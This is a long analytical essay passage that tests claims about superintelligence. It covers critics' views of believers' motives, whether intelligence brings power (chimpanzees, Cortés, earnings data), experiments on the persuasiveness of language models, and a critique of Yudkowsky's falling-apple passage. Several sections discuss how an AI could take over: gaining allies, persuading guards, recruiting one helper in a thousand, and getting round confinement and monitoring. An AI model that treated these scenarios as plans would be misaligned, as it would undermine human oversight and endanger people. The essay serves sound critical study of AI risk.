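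*The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), the Fortune profile that quotes Kapor, gives better evidence of motive than Kapor does. Kurzweil's father died of heart disease at 58. At the time of the profile, Kurzweil was 59, took more than 200 pills a day and intended never to die. He had given 40 speeches in a year at $25,000 each, and he owned a business that sold food supplements.

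Kurzweil replied that his outlook was about maths, not religion. His favourite example was the Human Genome Project, a fifteen-year plan that, by his account, had done 1 percent of its work after seven years. Seven more annual doublings would turn 1 percent into 128 percent, so the project was on schedule. Anyone can check this argument without knowing anything about his father. Its weakness is that he extended it to everything else, because he thought everything was becoming information technology. He expected poverty and disease to be gone by about 2029, when a child born in 2007 would leave college.

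In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2021) attributes the belief to vanity. He noticed that the people who most believe in machines with general intelligence also tend to think they are the smartest people around, which he saw as "clever people overestimating the importance of cleverness". Rao is good at drawing the two-by-two diagrams consultants use, and he compared these believers to himself worrying that somebody will discover a two-by-two that destroys the world. He thinks most talents don't tempt people into such fantasies, but intelligence, strength, cunning and beauty do.

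The teenage Yudkowsky is a good example of what Rao means, although part of his awe came from reading a book that made him feel stupid. Otherwise Rao offers little evidence. He mentions that people with record IQs have often led sad or unimpressive lives, but that is about whether intelligence helps people, not why anyone overrates it. Pinker, Chollet and Brooks have also built careers on their intelligence, and they reject the belief. Someone could test Rao's idea by asking a few thousand people how proud they are of their intelligence and how much power they think a superintelligence would have, then checking whether prouder people expect it to have more.

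Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website, combined the religious and psychological explanations in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site, Idle Words. He called the belief a "clever hack" that lets atheists have a god by imagining they will build one. He counted four ways it offers immortality: medicine could keep your body young, a computer could run a scan of your brain, an AI could reconstruct you from other people's memories, or, if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it could restore you from a backup.

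He also thought the belief made people grandiose. Bostrom had written that if a single teardrop stood for all the happiness in one life, the teardrops for the lives at stake could fill the Earth's oceans every second for 10²³ years. Even multiplied by a tiny probability, a number that large makes working on AI seem more important than fighting malaria or poverty. Cegłowski had heard similar arguments under communism, when people had to put up with shortages because the authorities were working on fixing the world. He added that the believers, like followers of any religion, needed money.

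The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a historical case for the same suspicion. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share leading figures and grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the movements' followers use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Gebru has called the dispute between people who want to speed AI up and people who expect it to kill everyone a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse.

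Some of the links are easy to confirm. Yudkowsky, for instance, was an Extropian before he was a rationalist. But people with a shared history can hold different beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, and many effective altruists, who mostly want to help the poor, were astonished to be accused of belonging to a eugenic conspiracy. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the thesis highly polemical, and Torres replied that this was in the eye of the beholder.

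The science writer Adam Becker concentrates on billionaires in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He describes an ideology of technological salvation that turns every problem into a problem about technology, promises an escape from every limit, including death, and justifies the endless growth that technology companies want anyway. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, also argues that Mars is a terrible place to live and that exponential trends come to an end, and neither argument depends on the billionaires' motives.

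Money is a plausible motive for people who sell AI. It explains much less about people who want governments to ban the most advanced AI, although they do raise funds and sell books.

### Believers return the charge

Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* answers that the religious comparison reveals more about the critics than about the singularity, and blames it on "intellectual poverty". This repeats the critics' mistake of judging their opponents instead of their opponents' arguments. Other believers accept part of the comparison. In a LessWrong discussion, *The Cult of Kurzweil*, one commenter thought there was "something to it" and mentioned the architect Paolo Soleri, who saw God as a possible future that people have a responsibility to create, not a being who already exists.

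In *Superstition in Retreat* (2011), Muehlhauser replied that magical explanations survive wherever people are still ignorant. People once explained lightning and disease this way, and they now do the same with the mind. The magical thinkers, in his view, are the philosophers who say that machines can't think and the computer scientists who act as if human intelligence were the highest possible. He described a cartoon from one of Kurzweil's books, in which a man tapes up a list of things that only humans can do while earlier sheets fall to the floor. He also pointed to Adam, a robot that in 2009 formed its own hypotheses about yeast and tested them.

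This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans are near the limit of intelligence, but Cegłowski said there was no reason to think so. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart. Someone can accept that and still doubt that such a mind could cure ageing or conquer the world. Muehlhauser's list of magical thinkers also includes AI researchers who expect machines to become kinder as they become smarter, which is what Yudkowsky expected in 1996.

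### From motive to falsehood

People can reach a true belief for bad reasons. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation partly to promote eugenics, but correlation coefficients still work. Cegłowski himself pointed out that the alchemists, who mixed chemistry with mysticism, were right that matter consists of tiny particles and that one metal can become another.

Wishful thinking also doesn't explain the fear very well. Most people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone would be delighted to be wrong, and Yudkowsky came to expect it after years of longing for the singularity. A critic can answer that the fear is rewarding too, because it lets a programmer feel like a comic-book hero. That may be true of some people. But if critics attribute hope to a wish for comfort and fear to a wish to be a hero, nothing believers could believe would count against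 the explanation.

Cegłowski had a better argument, which doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. Suppose people in robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you judge their arguments and can't find a flaw. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes and the remote compound, remember how such stories usually end, and don't go with them. He thought the outside view should make people hesitate about superintelligence, however good the arguments sound.

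Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used against Chollet, shows how much hesitation this might justify. Suppose 200 groups have predicted the imminent end of the world as we know it, and all of them were wrong. Under the rule, the next group has a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5 percent. If that group has evidence that is 50 times as likely to turn up when its prediction is true as when it is false, the chance rises to about 20 percent. Because the earlier groups were wrong, a new group needs strong evidence, but we can't infer from their record whether it has any.

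The answer also depends on which groups we count. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It suggests that religious stories may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger from AI compared with climate change. But a climate scientist's warning can sound as apocalyptic as a preacher's and still be based on temperature records and ice cores. And if we count predictions that a machine would soon do something only people could do, the record is much better. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, and he was off by one year.

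Cegłowski opened his talk with a story that supports the inside view. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Rather than dismiss this as another prophecy of the end of the world, the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could do this because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has laws like that for superintelligence, so people have to rely much more on judgement, which is where vanity and hope mislead them most.

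The critics therefore have good grounds for giving less weight to a believer's confidence. If Kurzweil says he is sure that he will live forever, his certainty is poor evidence, because he badly wants it to be true. That desire is a reason to check his curves more carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong, just as a drug may still work even if its maker paid for the trial.

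## Does greater intelligence bring power over others?

People who expect a superintelligence to overpower humanity can cite our relationship with chimpanzees as evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest chimpanzees have left to live in. If that is because people are smarter, a machine smarter than people might one day make similar decisions about us.

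### The chimpanzee argument

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a careful form of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He deliberately leaves out being better at achieving goals, because including it would make his version true by definition.

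The argument starts from the claim that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands mainly because humans are more intelligent. If chimpanzees could have chosen whether to create humans, they would have been wise to think twice. We can choose whether to create minds more intelligent than ours, so we should think twice too.

Carlsmith called the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", even though its conclusion is only that we should be careful. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people will choose how to build and train an AI. Carlsmith was still worried. He put the chance that power-seeking AI would permanently destroy humanity's prospects by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 percent.

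The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds leopards to the comparison. Chimpanzees are smarter than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards quite often kill them. Its author knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case, which suggests a threshold that humans have crossed and other animals haven't. There may be another threshold above us, but the author had seen no good reason to be 90 percent confident of it.

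A commenter pointed out that being smarter doesn't win every contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a more rational opponent, who works out that swerving is the only way to survive.

### Brains or culture?

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, and farming about 12,000. For about 94 percent of that time, people with brains like ours had no crops, cities or writing. In a passage quoted in the same LessWrong discussion, the writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes the change to culture, because better brains almost certainly didn't cause the growth in human power after the industrial revolution.

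Chapman exaggerates a little. People without farms had fire, spears and boats, and they had settled every continent except Antarctica. But his main point is sound, because an explanation of why humans became powerful when they did has to include something that changed at the time.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. A commenter in the discussion summarises some of his evidence. Chimpanzees do better than people at some tests of working memory and at games that reward random play. European explorers died in places where local people lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to find or prepare the food. Some isolated groups became too small to preserve complicated skills and forgot how to make boats.

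In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68 percent right, and the orangutans got 59 percent. On social tasks, such as copying someone's solution or following a gaze, the children got 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent.

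This suggests that human children start with a large advantage in learning from others but hardly any in working things out alone. The social tasks may have favoured the children because a human ran them. Toddlers also have many years of mental growth ahead. Still, if raw problem-solving explained human power, the children should have had a clear advantage in the physical tasks too.

Brains still matter. In the late 1940s, two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were their child, and she learned to say about four words. Growing up in human culture didn't make up for her lack of a human brain. The first *Homo sapiens* had that brain, but they lacked most of the culture that came later. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes the human leap as a product of both, and adds that most of it came gradually and late. Human power can't be credited to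 either one alone, because it depended on the two together.

The chimpanzee argument therefore needs a different second step. Humans dominate chimpanzees because human brains can absorb what other people have learned, and because people had thousands of generations to build up that knowledge.

### Machines that share what they know

AI doesn't have to start from nothing as the first humans did. Language models have already learned from far more writing than any person could read. Commenters on the LessWrong post expect AI to accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Educating a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and the expert eventually dies, but a computer can copy a trained model in minutes.

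Suppose a thousand copies of an AI each spend a day learning a different trade, and their makers can combine what the copies learned. The next day, every copy knows all thousand trades. A person who needed three years for each trade would take three thousand years to learn them all.

The post's author accepted that AI would probably be much better than people at passing on knowledge, but wasn't sure how much this would matter. Humans accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees barely do, which is almost a difference in kind, while an AI that accumulates it faster than we do differs from us only in degree. Another commenter doubted that someone in 1950 with a modern language model's code and enough computing power could have achieved much, because there was no internet to train the model on.

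The reply about copying repairs much of the chimpanzee argument. If human power comes from shared knowledge, a machine that shares knowledge better than we do has an advantage in what made us powerful. But copying spreads only what someone has already discovered, and a thousand copies of one model will tend to have the same blind spots.

### Cats, emus and Romans

Cegłowski's 2016 talk, published on Idle Words, gives humorous examples of intelligent beings failing to get their way. If Stephen Hawking wanted his cat in its carrier and the cat refused, knowing feline psychology wouldn't help him. Hawking couldn't use force, and Cegłowski thought an AI on a server would be in the same position. Einstein could have used force, but he would then have been relying on muscle, and the cat might have resisted him successfully. In Cegłowski's last example, the Australian army tried to massacre emus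 with machine guns in 1932 but gave up after the birds scattered.

The cats and emus won only for a while. Owners get cats to the vet every day with towels, treats and sedatives, and they decide whether the cats will ever have kittens. In 1934 Australian farmers collected more than 57,000 bounties on emus in six months. People lose individual fights with animals, but they can try again with a better method, and the animals don't understand what the fight is about. The examples count against the idea of a superintelligence that wins at once and by talking alone, but not against one that has time to try again.

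Alexander Kruel's example is harder to answer. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), he imagined sending a hundred of today's best scientists and military strategists back in time to conquer the Roman Empire. He wrote that even with machine guns, they would run out of ammunition and the Romans would adapt. The visitors would know how a smartphone works, but making one takes a technological civilization. He compared the empire to our society, the hundred people to an AI's initial resources, and the guns to the computer it runs on.

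One commenter replied, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards", referring to the men who conquered the Aztecs. Another said the Spaniards could improvise, and recalled that they had climbed a volcano to get sulphur for gunpowder. Kruel's defenders answered that nobody could build a tank with a volcano and a pocket knife. A fast-thinking AI might experience centuries in which to plan, but if the plan takes other people a century to carry out, the Romans have that long to stop it. In a follow-up thread, *How would you take over Rome?*, a commenter thought the visitors couldn't even keep their weapons secret, because a provincial governor would notice anyone doing mysterious things with a group of metalsmiths.

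Kruel's example shows that knowledge can be nearly useless without an economy to apply it. The hundred visitors would have had a much better chance if Rome had already had arms factories they could order from. The example is less convincing as a picture of an AI today, because chip plants, laboratories and power stations already exist, and many of them are connected to the internet.

### Cortés and Pizarro

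Small groups have done better in real conquests than Kruel's example suggests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years had conquered an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that the conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled among themselves. Their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not enormously so. He concluded that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think.

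Readers objected that European diseases were a major cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew that caveat after reading three long history books. His case is helped by the third conqueror in his title, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized Goa and Malacca for Portugal in a part of the world where Europeans brought no devastating new diseases. But Afonso captured ports rather than whole empires. In Mexico, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, and he took it the next year after a smallpox epidemic, with tens of thousands of local allies.

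The famous conquests are the ones that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, by contrast, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

The conquests are evidence for version 4 of the capability premise (that a superintelligence could do enough to defeat humanity), since they show that a few people can sometimes defeat millions. But they aren't evidence that greater intelligence makes this possible, because the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had better equipment, more experience of conquest, and allies who already hated the Aztecs. To do the same, an AI would need its own equivalents of these advantages, and allies might be the easiest to get.

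### Do cleverer people get more?

Earnings are a rough measure of power, but governments record them for nearly everyone. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's test for conscripts. Men who earned more had generally scored higher, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

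In its announcement of the results, the University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed to luck and social background as likely explanations. It also noted that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary note, used very similar Finnish army records and found that ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings had an average test score at about the 68th percentile, and the top 1 percent of earners were at the 80th. Terviö couldn't explain why the two countries differ. In both, the average top earner is bright but not extraordinary. Even in Finland, 71 percent of the top 1 percent of earners scored below the highest of the army's nine grades.

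Both comparisons sort men by income and then compare their intelligence. To see what intelligence brings, it makes more sense to sort them by test score and compare their earnings. When Terviö did this, earnings rose all the way up the scale, somewhat more steeply at the top. Intelligence seems to keep helping, although many other things also affect who gets rich.

Differences in intelligence among people are a poor guide to minds outside the human range, because healthy adults have brains of similar size, made of cells that work at similar speeds, and live for similar lengths of time. In the same way, we couldn't learn much about what a crane can do from a survey of whether stronger men earn more. Intelligence test scores only rank people against one another, so nobody can say how many standard deviations above us a machine would be. The commentator Hanania has argued that extra intelligence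 brings diminishing returns, but if that claim relies on differences between people, it doesn't show much about machines either.

### How persuasive is AI?

An AI without hands needs people to act for it, at least at first, so the fear depends heavily on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

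Models told to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and models told to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of everything they tried would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. A better model or method could exceed that. The gains from size look more limited, since each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, getting from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing power. But two versions of GPT-4o of equal size that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so developers have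 cheaper ways to make a model more persuasive than adding computing power.

Newer models have been more persuasive than professional campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and could respond to what people said.

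Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made a fairer comparison. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They could choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

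| Who did the persuading | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The AI was clearly more persuasive, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than its average. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI increased donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

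The slowed-down AI is the most informative case for the question of magic. It did no better than the coached debaters, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the slowed-down one made about 12. Making more claims helped, whether or not they were accurate. The AI seems to persuade as a well-read debater who typed very fast would, rather than by exploiting some newly discovered weakness in the human mind.

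Reading speed is likely to limit that method. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes most adults around eight minutes to read, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Persuasive skill also seems to add little. In the table, people with years of competitive debating experience outperformed members of the public by fewer than four points. The effects also faded over time. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

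Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested 14,779 people with real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds weren't the ones that got the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Signing a petition also takes little effort. Nobody has tested whether an AI can persuade a guard to do something the guard believes is dangerous, and an experiment with today's models couldn't settle whether a superintelligence could.

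A hostile AI might not need to be very persuasive on average. If one person in a thousand would help it, and it asked 3,000 people, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But nearly 3,000 others would have heard the request, and any of them could report it.

### Feats that look like magic

Expertium, the blogger who thinks people are too quick to call things magic, would consider these experiments a poor guide to what an exceptional persuader can do. His examples include Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison. Expertium offers Guzmán's case as a reason to doubt that people could safely confine a superintelligence to a text-only chat.

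When Expertium posted the list on LessWrong, commenters disputed most of the examples. They noted that Guzmán went to prison with money and connections, that associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the staff, and that his brother ran the cartel. Surrounded bank robbers usually have good reasons to surrender, so Voss may have talked them into what was best for them anyway. Trevor Rainbolt, who can identify a country from a photograph of its sky, says that his skill comes largely from practice. The person in each example seems to be a specialist, and specialists can outperform people without being smarter than them, as a chess program does when it beats the world champion.

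Expertium replied that he counts persuasion and managing a network of dangerous people as forms of intelligence. He agreed that a confined AI wouldn't have Guzmán's money but doubted that this would matter much. He concedes too much, because his reply makes the link between intelligence and these feats true by definition.

A better defence from another commenter is that each of these people has one extraordinary ability, but an AI could have all of them and use them in many places at once. Language models already have expert knowledge of far more fields than any person does. The need for practice isn't much of an objection either if a machine can practise faster than we can and copy the result. The only advantage on the list that a machine couldn't get by practising is Guzmán's loyal organisation outside the walls.

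### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on the difference between intelligence and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people who worry about superintelligence confuse the two, and that humans became powerful by making and using tools, not by growing better brains. As Velikov summarises their argument, "superintelligence" stops being a coherent idea once we separate capability from power.

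The distinction matters because people can limit an AI's power without limiting its intelligence. Companies can give an AI access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs like household circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts and takes the danger seriously, made a related point in 2022 in a list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk. She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice may spend much of her day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the people who lived between them, and from institutions such as banks and the internet that let strangers cooperate. Today's geniuses also live much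 as other people do. Grace concluded that a machine with the intelligence of one human would have hardly any power on its own, and that what it could do would depend on how it joined human society.

A machine trained on the internet has a large part of Bob's inheritance from its first day, so it isn't in Alice's position. It lacks the rest, such as a bank account, legal rights and neighbours who will help him. Grace's argument applies well to a machine that is about as clever as one person and has no friends, but less well to a million copies that cooperate.

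Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is a tool in the ordinary sense. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accuses them of jumping from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can choose, use and make tools. If human power comes from tools, a machine that uses tools better than we do could become more powerful than us. Carlsmith adds that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power, because power would help it reach that goal.

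Greater intelligence could bring power over others without any exotic abilities. One commenter on Expertium's post thought people would put the first superhuman AI to work in a company or a government. An AI in charge of a company could pay people to do whatever it couldn't do itself, and they would have no more reason to refuse than any other employees.

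## How much can be worked out by thought alone?

A machine that could learn nearly everything from very little evidence would need much less help from people. Yudkowsky imagined such minds in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. People who say he treats intelligence as magic often criticise a passage in it about a falling apple.

### The apple and the webcam

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, which people work out form a kind of picture. A second picture arrives ten years later. By the time a third arrives, physicists understand much of the five-dimensional world the pictures show. The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent,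 and they seem to be running our universe as a simulation. Humanity secretly takes over their world, which takes three days of their time and half a billion years of ours.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information his senses gave him. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

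One frame shows where the apple is, two show how fast it is moving, and three show whether its speed is changing. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple moves about 11 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If each pixel covers a millimetre, rounding to the nearest pixel could make that figure wrong by up to 2 millimetres, so the machine could estimate the acceleration to within about 18 percent. It could reduce the error by averaging over all the pixels along the apple's edge.

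Yudkowsky stated a limit on how much a mind can learn from data, which is that we can't expect one bit of evidence to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. N bits can therefore single out at most one of 2^N equally likely hypotheses. Twenty yes-or-no questions, for example, can pick one object out of 1,048,576. Three frames from an old webcam (640 × 480 pixels, with 24 bits each) contain about 22 million bits, while a program encoding the laws of general relativity might need only a few thousand. If every bit in the video were useful, three frames would contain more than enough information to single out those laws.

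A blogger called titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, argued in a 2023 investigation of the passage that most of the data in a video of a falling apple has nothing to do with gravity. A 400-megapixel camera provides hardly more information than a toy one if the lens cap is on. And once twenty frames have shown an apple falling at a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

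The video wouldn't even show that masses attract each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives about a tenth of that distance because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. The webcam would record two apples falling side by side without getting any closer, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by that idea, the machine would have to assume that something enormous lies out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force.

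General relativity is even harder to detect, because near the Earth its predictions hardly differ from Newton's. The relative size of the difference at a planet's surface is roughly

GM / (rc²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass, r its radius and c the speed of light. For the Earth this comes to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of five metres, the difference is about 3.5 billionths of a metre, a few millionths of one of the webcam's pixels. Even if the machine could measure that, it couldn't tell whether Einstein was right or the Earth was very slightly heavier than it had thought.

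The rule for weighing evidence shows why more frames wouldn't help:

odds after the video = odds before × P(video, if Einstein is right) / P(video, if Newton is right)

If both theories make the video equally likely, the fraction is 1, and three million frames do not change the odds. A mind that prefers simple theories would start with odds in Newton's favour.

### Thinking of a theory and having grounds for it

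titotal allowed that the passage might mean only that the machine would invent the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries with 57 dimensions. Read that way, Yudkowsky may well be right. The accelerating spaceship even helps him, because Einstein's theory grew out of the thought that a person in a closed box can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the box is accelerating upwards. A clever enough mind could have that thought while watching an apple. But it could have countless others too, and it would have no grounds for believing this one until it found something that would look different if the theory were false.

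In the investigation, titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites them to try the deduction themselves. Near the end, titotal admits that both are computer graphics and that the programs that made them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

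The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had the same problem with real data. In 1846, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted, so he calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain it. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Mercury was straying too, by an amount now known to be about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was the cause, and people soon began to look for a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, although his reasoning was about as good as it had been for Neptune.

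Einstein's theory gives the 43 arcseconds without any adjustment to fit the data. A physicist's column, *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026), points out that this only explained something astronomers already knew. The theory also made a new prediction, that the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers checked it during an eclipse in 1919. The column contrasts physics with mathematics, where a valid proof settles the question. Physicists already have several theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental evidence to decide between them. A superintelligence might produce a better theory in an afternoon, but we would still need experimental evidence to know whether it was true.

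Some researchers doubt that current AI could even propose a theory like general relativity. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind's argument that Newton's physics was so accurate that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to learn from. He argues that such a system would have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding a planet. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) likewise find that AI has become very good at prediction in physics but can't pose the right questions.

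These claims are about today's systems and may not stay true for long. ARIA, a British research-funding agency, built five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws, and had AI agents investigate them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that one model found all five laws of the chemistry world, though neither of the two newest models found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics world. The agents found these laws by running experiments, which the machine with the webcam can't do.

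titotal also thinks that no real AI would be as deprived as the one in the story. An AI with access to the internet can simply look up general relativity. But the point about evidence still rules out version 1 of the capability premise (that a superintelligence could do anything imaginable), because no mind can learn what its evidence doesn't contain. Version 2 (anything that physics allows) survives, since it lets the machine build telescopes and wait for eclipses. Version 3 (quickly and with few resources) fails wherever an answer depends on observations that nobody has made yet. If the information needed to cure Alzheimer's disease is already in published papers, a superintelligence might find the cure by thinking. If it isn't, thinking won't be enough.

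### How much is in a photograph?

Ordinary data can contain much more than people notice. In May 2025 Scott Alexander tested this with GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View picture was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, could name the exact California beach in a photograph that seemed to show little but sand, surf and a kite. Some readers suspected it had cheated, for example by reading location data hidden in the file.

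Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes how Alexander tried to prevent this. He used one very dull Street View scene and several of his own old photographs that had never been online. He pasted screenshots of them into a drawing program to remove hidden data, and flipped them left to right. He also gave the model Piper's long set of instructions to list what it can see, keep at least two possibilities open and try to disprove its favourite.

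| What the photograph showed | Where it was | What o3 guessed |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A student's room | Northern California | Ohio, but with the right period |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
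| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| A suburban house | Westland, Michigan | A suburb of Minneapolis |

When Alexander added that the picture of the river was from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong to first place, but it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

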